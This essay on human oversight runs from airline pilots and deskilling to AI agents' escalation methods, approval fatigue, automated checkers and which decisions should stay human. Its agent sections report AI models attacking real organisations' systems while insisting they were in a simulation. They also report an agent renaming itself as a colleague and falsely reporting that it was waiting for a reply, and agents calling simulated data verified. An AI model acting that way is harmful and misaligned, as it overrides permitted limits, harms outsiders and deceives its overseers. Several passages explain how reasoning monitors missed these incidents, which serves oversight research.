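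Even the weaker version makes serious malfunctions sound common, since it implies that 2 million of every 10 million flights have one. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at 2 in 10 million, so the same 10 million flights would include about two fatal accidents. Airliners have backups for nearly everything, so most of the flights with a malfunction would have ended safely even if the crew had done very little.

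What matters is how many of the malfunctions would have killed people without a pilot's help, and nobody has measured that. It is possible to work out how many there would need to be. If human error contributes to 80% of the fatal accidents, that is 1.6 of the two. Pilots prevent more accidents than human error helps to cause if the share of malfunctions that would otherwise be fatal is above

1.6 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1 in 1.25 million

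That threshold is very low, and pilots almost certainly exceed it. The 80% also includes errors by people other than pilots, which lowers the threshold further. But the calculation compares today's airliners with the same airliners without pilots, and nobody proposes flying those. A new aircraft designed to need fewer pilots would have its own way of handling many of those malfunctions, so we can't tell from the 20% figure whether it would be more dangerous.

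The figure also doesn't measure how well pilots handle malfunctions. Chandra and colleagues read 20 reports that pilots had submitted to a confidential safety database. Nearly all the crews failed to fix the problem in the air, and about half had trouble diagnosing it. Most diverted or turned back and landed safely. Checklists helped in most cases but were inadequate in some cases of multiple failures. In an earlier study of 107 such reports about emergencies, only 25 described a situation handled well. Pilots choose what to report and may be more likely to file a report when something has gone badly, so neither sample gives a true success rate.

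Holbrook and colleagues want airlines to collect the missing evidence from flight recordings and interviews. Recordings alone can mislead. In one analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at American airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published route and heights. The others may have been sensible detours around storms, or the procedures may have been poorly designed, and it is impossible to tell which from the tracks alone. American law does allow for procedures that don't fit. In an emergency that needs immediate action, a captain may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. This residual authority is useful only if the captain has the skill to exercise it.

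### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mostly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that skill might be missing. She pointed out that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.

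Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both hard. People can stay alert for only about half an hour when watching something on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and a current picture of what the machine has been doing, which takes time to build. People also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training people. Simulators help, but she noted that they can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

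Her argument doesn't show that automation makes a system less safe overall. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a pilot has to take over 12 times a year and gets it wrong 5% of the time, which makes 0.6 failures a year. Better automation then cuts the takeovers to 1.2 a year, and lack of practice raises the share of failures to 20%. The result is

1.2 × 0.20 = 0.24 failures a year

which is 60% fewer, although the pilot has become four times as likely to fail when it counts. The pilot's failure rate would have to reach 50% before the automation did more harm than good. An investigator who looked only at the takeovers would see pilots getting worse, and an airline that looked only at the total would see no reason to train them more. Both would be missing something, because training that brought the failure rate back to 5% would cut the 0.24 to 0.06.

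### Evidence of deskilling

Pilots may have become worse at handling engine failures as engines became more reliable. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1998 industry study which found that engines had become much more reliable over 20 years, while the rate of accidents in which crews responded wrongly to an engine malfunction had stayed about the same. If there were fewer malfunctions but as many such accidents, crews must have mishandled a larger share of the malfunctions. This may be partly because pilots no longer started their careers as flight engineers, who learned engines thoroughly. A later study of 476 accidents suggests the opposite, as crews responded inappropriately in 25% of cases in the oldest aircraft and 4% in the newest. It didn't separate the effect of better displays from that of practice, so the findings could both be right.

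Tests of airline pilots suggest that the thinking skills needed for manual flying fade faster than the skill of handling the aircraft. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising instrument failures.

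Hand-flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and found that recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. The study compared groups at one time and didn't track individual pilots over time, but the pattern is what Bainbridge would have expected. Qantas 32 was a long-haul flight, and its captain had to fly the final part of the approach by hand.

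Medicine provides a more recent test. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to point out growths in the bowel during some colonoscopies but not others. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

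Whether the doctors had lost skill is much less certain. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The clinics were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including the 734 done with AI, or 74% more than in the first, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so something besides the loss of its help may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to looking less carefully, which might be easier to reverse.

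A follow-up study could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to regular periods without AI and measuring how much they find. This matters to hospitals because the AI may fail or a doctor may move to a clinic without it. But if the AI is always available and finds more than unaided doctors do, some loss of unaided skill could be acceptable.

### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps. Airlines could then operate some long routes with two pilots instead of three or four. The European aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to examine whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment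 for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

A pilot may fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no sensor system that could detect the full range of symptoms as well as a colleague could, and a check by cabin crew every 15 minutes would often come too late. In their own simulator trial, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

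The sleeping pilot is not an immediate backup either. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research. The simulator trial found no effect of grogginess on performance, but it had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake when the test emergency began. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask. The pilot flying alone may also need to use the toilet, since healthy pilots go about every two hours on average and the solo periods in the study lasted up to two and a half hours.

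Finally, a lone pilot has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated failure, a pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, reports a joint NASA and FAA experiment in which eighteen crews in a Boeing 737 simulator had to deal with a broken generator drive, which set off many warning lights at once. Six crews had two pilots throughout, six had one pilot, and six had a second pilot who returned two minutes after the failure. Three of the crews with two pilots throughout chose the correct checklist first, compared with only one crew in each of the other groups.

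With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. Even among the full crews, half started with the wrong checklist. In seven of the 18 flights, the cabin lost pressure because nobody kept resetting the air supply, and only two of those seven crews put on their oxygen masks. A second pilot probably helps, but both pilots can miss the same problem.

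The European conclusion applies to present cockpits. Manufacturers told the researchers that future aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, but gave no details, so Rutten and colleagues couldn't estimate how well these would work. They found that nobody has shown solo cruising to be as safe, but they did not show that it is more dangerous. Pilots already fly alone for short periods, because current European guidance lets a colleague nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. Solo cruising would give each pilot more chance to rest before landing, though the researchers couldn't say whether pilots would arrive less tired.

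Smaller crews have a good precedent. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer to watch the engines and other systems, until ECAM and similar systems took over most of that work, and flying has become much safer since. Part of the second pilot's work could also be automated. Software could check a choice of diversion airport against weather and runway length, and the researchers expect suitable aircraft to begin an emergency descent automatically.

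Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft without a pilot, had its first complete use in a real emergency in December 2025. After a twin-engined turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado, the system took control, chose an airport, announced its plans over the radio and landed. According to the aircraft's operator, the two pilots on board had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but let the system continue. The aircraft was otherwise flyable, so the landing is little evidence of how such a system would cope with damage like that of Qantas 32.

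In *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago and Hansman (2026) studied failures on airliners from 2000 to 2024 and found that pilots' responses had improved for relatively simple systems but that gaps remained for highly complex ones. Better software might help most with these complex failures. ECAM handled each fault with a separate procedure, so it advised the Qantas crew to pump fuel towards a leak. A current AI model could compare that advice with the damage reports and point out the conflict, much as the pilots did.

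Proving that such a system is dependable would be harder than building it. Regulators generally expect a fault that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a fault, so engineers also rely on analysis and independent backups. A manufacturer could learn a lot from simulated failures chosen by outsiders, as DARPA did for its AI agents. The test could compare a lone pilot who has the new system with two pilots who don't.

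## AI agents that must decide when to ask a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. Many agents have nobody watching them the way an airline pilot watches a plane, able to notice that something is wrong before any alarm sounds. Instead, developers often expect the agent to call a person when it runs into trouble. A similar arrangement failed in the San Francisco blackout because too many cars asked for help at once. The arrangement can also fail because the agent doesn't ask, since an unanticipated exception may give it no sign that it needs help.

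### Methods for deciding when to ask

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The agent reports its confidence in each answer, and answers below a cut-off go to a person. Developers set the cut-off using past cases with known answers. A higher cut-off lets fewer errors through but gives people more work. The method works if the agent tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong than when it is right, even if the percentages are inaccurate. For example, an agent that reports 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong is badly overconfident, but a cut-off of 97% would catch every error. If an agent is right 70% of the time and reports 70% for every answer, its confidence is accurate on average, but no cut-off can separate its errors from its correct answers.

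Developers can also have a program check whether a case resembles those the agent learned from. The program turns each case into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the nearest familiar cases, and refers it to a person if that distance is too great. This can catch a case on which the agent is confident but wrong. However, it can also flag easy cases, such as an invoice that is unfamiliar only because of its typeface, and miss exceptions that look ordinary, such as an order based on a false stock figure.

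In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can, in general, learn to pick out unfamiliar cases after seeing only familiar ones, however many examples it gets. By "learn" they meant getting the error as close as anyone likes to the lowest that type of detector could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be.

Suppose a program learns to detect forged invoices by training on genuine ones. Later forgeries might have absurdly large totals, or they might look just like small genuine bills and outnumber them. The training data are the same either way, so the program builds the same detector, but a detector that suits one case does badly in the other.

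The problem is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, as in the second future, but *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when they don't. It also finds that under a looser standard of learning, detection becomes learnable in several settings where it otherwise isn't. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) gives practical conditions under which detection can be learned. The theorem's starting assumption also fits a large model less well, because the model was trained on far more than the familiar cases of one job. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but a detector can still be good enough for a particular job.

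Both methods look only at the machine. Learning to defer, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also takes account of the person. Developers train the system on cases that record the right answer and what a person decided. For each new case, it estimates both error rates and asks for help if

agent's expected error − person's expected error > cost of asking

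with the cost expressed on the same scale as the errors. Suppose that asking costs as much as five percentage points of error. If the agent has a 40% chance of misreading a blurred scan and the specialist has a 45% chance, the agent should go ahead, however uncertain it is. If the chances are 10% and 1%, it should ask. The method needs records of how people did on similar cases, which nobody has for an event without precedent. It can also go wrong if the records come from rested specialists and the questions go to tired ones.

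Unlike the other methods, conformal prediction offers a guarantee. Suppose an agent sorts insurance claims into four categories, and its developers have 999 past claims that it didn't train on, called calibration data. They give each claim's correct category a score, which is higher the lower the probability the agent assigned to that category. They rank the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th as a limit. For a new claim, the agent lists every category that scores at or below the limit. It goes ahead if the list contains exactly one category and asks a person otherwise.

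If the new claim comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct category is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls within the limit at least 90% of the time. This rate is an average over all claims, and the error rate can be higher among claims that produce a one-category list. At most 10% of all claims can get a single, wrong category, but if only half of all claims produce a one-category list, up to 20% of those lists could be wrong.

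The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration data. If 5% of claims are of a new kind and the agent's list always misses their correct category, the share of all lists that contain the correct category falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The agent may still list a single category for each new claim and never ask a person.

### How much a review is worth

The value of asking a person depends on where the agent's errors are. Suppose an agent working alone would get 900 of 1,000 cases right. It escalates the 200 it is least certain about, and people get 90% of those right.

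| Agent's errors among the 200 escalated cases | Agent's errors left in the other 800 | People's errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 20 | 98% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 96% |
| 20 (spread evenly) | 80 | 20 | 90% |

If the agent's errors are spread evenly across all cases, the company pays for 200 reviews and gains no accuracy, because the reviewers make as many mistakes as they fix. Even perfect reviewers would raise accuracy only from 90% to 92%. If all the errors are among the escalated cases, the agent gets half of those cases wrong, so even a mediocre reviewer helps. But cases that confuse an agent may also confuse people, and a reviewer who got only half of them right would leave overall accuracy at 90%.

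In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference between real agents. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated how confident it was in its answer. They used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each agent and the other half to test whether the agent and its reviewers together would reach 76% accuracy. By themselves, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet the target, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

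A comparison with random checks shows what the stated confidence was worth. To leave a margin, the researchers aimed for 81% when they chose the cut-offs, and they assumed that people would get 90% of reviewed cases right. If people had reviewed GPT-5.4's cases at random, they would have needed to review

(81 − 72.8) ÷ (90 − 72.8) ≈ 48%

of them, assuming its accuracy was about the same in both halves of the data. GPT-5.4's confidence therefore saved about 9 reviews per 100 cases, and Sonnet 5's saved about 19. Another agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five different confidence values in the whole test, which left few cut-offs to choose from.

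The 90% accuracy for clinicians is an assumption, since no clinician reviewed any of these cases. It also limits overall accuracy to 90% at any cut-off, because no agent reached 90% even on the answers it was surest of. A hospital would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy on the cases an agent escalates, which may be harder than average.

### How often agents stop in practice

Many companies have kept agents' tasks short and relied less on the agents' judgement about when to ask. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the developers of 86 agents in regular or pilot use and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most had time to ask, since 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Agents now work on much longer tasks than they did at the time of the survey.

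Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of the agents depended mainly on human evaluation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) cites this figure in a discussion of human oversight, along with the review rates for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. In the original survey, the figure refers to how developers judge whether their agents work well, not to the share of agents whose actions a person approves.

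Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how often the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, gives the study's rates for those tasks as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions, where a turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

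Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask about a vague request in 13%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. So about 71% of the stops concerned something the user had to decide or supply. A more capable agent might guess users' preferences better, but it would still need some of these answers, because the user has authority over decisions the instructions left open.

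These figures are encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show that the agent asks at the right moments. They also omit every case in which the agent should have asked but carried on instead.

New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, though they may also have interrupted more because they set harder tasks.

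In one run studied by Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, without ever checking that it had asked the right person.

One study's main analysis covered 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified. An AI model classified the runs without a human check, and the study left out successful runs, which may also contain ignored warnings. Still, if the evidence was usually there, better detection of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't have been enough, because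 the agents also needed to act on what they had already found.

### A simulation that was real

In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The people running the tests had told the models in the instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. This is the kind of exception in which a system is misinformed about its own situation.

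Anthropic first said, in July, that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise its instructions described. In September, after a closer study, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. In the most serious incident, the model met clear signs that its surroundings were real but kept stating that they were simulated. Researchers then showed separate copies of the same model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

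The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but its reasoning during the task was biased towards carrying on. A confidence threshold would probably have helped little, because the model's own account of its situation was wrong. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unmistakable.

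In one of the other incidents, the model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In most re-runs it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck. In another, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The fourth incident shows that an agent that rightly decides to stop also needs a working way to do so. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to exit. It couldn't, and went on to attack an outsider's machine.

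Staff could have settled the main question in a minute by checking whether the test was connected to the internet. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so there was plenty of time to ask. Another remedy was to isolate the tests properly, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation wouldn't depend on a model doubting its instructions.

In a simulated version of the most serious incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the model involved. Anthropic is unsure how well this predicts behaviour outside a test. Anthropic has also brought in METR, an independent research firm, for an investigation with a planned initial period of eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

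### Approval fatigue

If an agent can't be trusted to ask at the right moment, its developers can make it ask before every risky action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this stops working as agents do more. An agent produces plans, actions and messages faster than anyone can read them. It asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. People also do less of the work themselves and lose the skill they need to spot mistakes, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants.

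People then look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper is a position statement based on other people's studies, and some of its evidence on lost skills is preliminary. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people in the loop, and they recommend deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers so that they stay alert, and practice to maintain their skills.

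The evidence that people pay too little attention to agents' permission requests is quite strong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. That rate alone proves little, because most requests are presumably harmless. But the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

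Fatigue partly explains why testers rarely refused dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even 17% is very low, so cutting the number of requests wouldn't be enough. The form of the question may matter more. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a line of computer code. Some of those rejections will reflect taste rather than danger.

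### Letting another machine check

An obvious objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that a hurried person may be the wrong judge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Someone who glances at one command during such a task knows much less about the work than the agent, and may well handle an exception worse.

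In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers saw, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they refused only six that it let through. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, so the testers improved the result by only about half a percentage point, at least when they had to review everything.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. The experiment didn't measure how often the automated check blocks harmless commands. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them may explain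 some of the gap. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that it misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

Those misses matter more if the checker and the agent tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that models trained on similar data may share blind spots, so that

errors that get through = agent's error rate × checker's miss rate + extra from shared blind spots

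Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 2% of tasks, and a checker misses 10% of errors planted by somebody else. If the agent and checker fail independently, an error gets through in 0.2% of tasks, or one in 500. If the checker misses 40% of the agent's own errors, one gets through in 0.8% of tasks, or one in 125. A company can test whether the failures are independent by comparing the checker's miss rates on the agent's errors and on planted ones.

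Ghanem's wider hypothesis is that models which write, defend and test software will fail together. One of Anthropic's results fits it. The company tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did reliably catch such behaviour. A checker may do better if it judges the evidence without the agent's explanation, as the separate copies of the model did.

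A different type of checker can also help, such as the conventional programs Ghanem suggests, which test code against fixed rules. These programs don't share a language model's tendencies, but they catch only the faults their rules cover. A person can also check the work independently, but is less independent after reading the machine's assessment. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its own experiment suggests that this review has to be much more thorough than the glance people usually give a permission request.

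## Which decisions should stay with people

The view that people should decide because they decide better is easy to confuse with the view that they should decide even if they don't. If accuracy is all that counts, testers who approve dangerous commands at a glance have a weak claim to the decision, and so do bail judges whose overrides are no better than random choices. Many people would still object to a machine that passed prison sentences or chose whom to bomb, however few mistakes it made.

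Measurement can settle the first claim, though the answer may change with each new model. It can also show how many extra mistakes would result from acting on the second claim. If a machine would get 10 cases in 1,000 wrong and a person would get 30 wrong, keeping the person means 20 more people suffer a mistake in every 1,000 cases. Anyone who defends keeping the person has to explain what makes up for those extra mistakes.

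*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why lawmakers put a person into an automated decision. The person may be there to correct errors or take over when the machine breaks down. They may also be there to give reasons, show respect to the people affected, take responsibility, slow things down, preserve a job, help users deal with the system, or show that the government has done something. Lawmakers rarely specify which of these they intend, so it is hard to tell whether the person is succeeding. If the law keeps a driver in an automated truck to preserve the job, for instance, the driver succeeds by being there, even if the truck crashes more often.

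### Someone to answer for it

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican that "certain decisions must never be delegated", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He meant decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force. One of his reasons was responsibility, and he warned that giving machines legal personhood could leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his May 2026 encyclical, he writes that AI systems do not bear responsibility for consequences.

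The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians. Its programmers couldn't have predicted what it would do, its commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that armies therefore shouldn't use such weapons.

Somebody should be answerable, but that person doesn't have to decide each case. A company that makes faulty brakes has to answer for them even though none of its staff were in the car. A legislature can similarly make whoever deploys an AI system pay for the harm it does, without requiring proof of carelessness. Sparrow was concerned with blame, which money doesn't settle. But a commander who sends a weapon into a town knowing it can't reliably recognise civilians has already made a blameworthy choice. Leo himself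 placed responsibility for AI agents' actions with their human creators, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*.

Adding a person to the loop can even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. The anthropologist M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but blaming the operator protects the technology and the people who built or bought it.

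Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that hit another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type too small for the two helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with negligent homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Nobody who developed or introduced the system faced known consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers.

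The captain's choice contributed to the collision, so he wasn't purely a scapegoat. Crootof and colleagues suggest a fair test, which is whether the person had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The captain had the power but lacked the information. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from people in the loop to people outside it, which makes sense whenever the operator lacked any of these.

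### A hearing and reasons

People who face a serious decision usually want to tell their side and find out why they lost. Michigan's unemployment agency gave many claimants little chance to do either. Its software, MiDAS, accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many never checked. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed.

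The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly what the reviewers contributed, and an error rate of 44% is still very high. The accused first needed to learn of the charge, before they lost any money. A letter by post and a rule against treating silence as guilt would have helped no matter who read the replies.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the argument from dignity. In the weak version, a human decision-maker matters because they can listen, consider the circumstances and change the result. A machine might do these things too. A current language model can ask someone what happened and explain a decision in plain words. Its explanation may not match what actually produced the decision, but people also invent reasons afterwards. Rerunning the case with one fact changed would show more reliably whether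 that fact affected the result.

The strong version of the case for keeping people in the loop is that being judged by a person is itself a form of respect. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a good reason for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A judge who sends someone to jail could in principle stand trial under the same law, and knows what losing a year of life means. Greater accuracy wouldn't give a machine either of those qualities, so the argument holds even if machines make far fewer mistakes. However, it doesn't show that the respect is worth any number of extra errors, and being judged by a person may be little comfort to someone wrongly jailed.

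In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argued that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might be preferable to a right to a human one. But Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part. Whether the data had come from a third party or had been gathered for that particular decision mattered far more. An agency that wants people to accept its decisions might therefore gain more by collecting its own data than by adding an official's signature.

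### Questions that data can't settle

*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), the American bishops' summary of the encyclical, calls moral judgement in war "an exclusively human domain". As noted earlier, Wood and Rebera's claim that nobody can codify such judgement doesn't show that machines lack it. A better argument concerns questions people disagree on even when they agree on the facts.

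Take a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. Let p be the chance that the defendant will commit a crime if released. Count the harm of jailing someone who would have committed no crime as 1, and the harm of releasing someone who does commit one as k. Jail does less expected harm if

p × k > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

The judge should jail anyone whose risk is above 20% if k is 4, or above 10% if k is 9. Two people can therefore accept the same risk estimate of 15% and disagree about whether to jail the defendant, and they can't determine what k should be by collecting more data on defendants.

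A machine may estimate p better than any judge, but that gives it no authority to choose k. Nor does a machine have the authority to set the budget behind Arkansas's care formula. These are questions of residual authority, and there is a strong case for leaving them to people whom the public can question and vote out. The case for giving them to each judge is weaker, since a defendant's freedom would then depend on which judge was on duty. A legislature could set the threshold once and let judges depart from it for stated reasons. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, Leo said in his October address that the most urgent need is for institutions that can put ethical principles into practice.

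People can also refuse to carry out orders. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch warned that a dictator with autonomous weapons wouldn't have to worry that his troops might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that can enforce a cruel policy with machines doesn't have to persuade or frighten thousands of people into enforcing it. This is a serious reason to keep people in police forces and armies even if machines follow orders more accurately. But officials also refuse for bad reasons. In 2015, after the Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences that a machine would have issued.

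### The case against human discretion

Asylum hearings in the United States offer most of what defenders of human decisions want, because applicants can speak to a judge, who must give reasons. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared judges who heard similar groups of applicants. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted it to 88%. At least one of them must have been getting many cases wrong. Software can also be wrong, but it would at least treat identical applications the same way, and an auditor could test it on thousands of applications.

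Human decisions also take time. A missile that appears 10 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 33 seconds. If an officer had to approve each defensive shot, some missiles would get through and kill sailors. By 2016 more than thirty countries had air, rocket or missile defences that could fire automatically while a person supervised, according to research that Crootof and colleagues cite. Leo's address left some room for such systems. He called for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions on force, which a captain might provide by setting limits before switching the system on. But he also repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so any exception for these defences would presumably have to be narrow.

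Another objection is that a person in the loop may protect the system more than the public. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies, including laws and guidelines. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that an agency can satisfy the first group by having someone approve the algorithm's decisions without examining them. Discretion often makes decisions worse, and none of the seven policies defines "meaningful". An agency can therefore praise an algorithm as more objective than people, then point to human review when someone complains about it.

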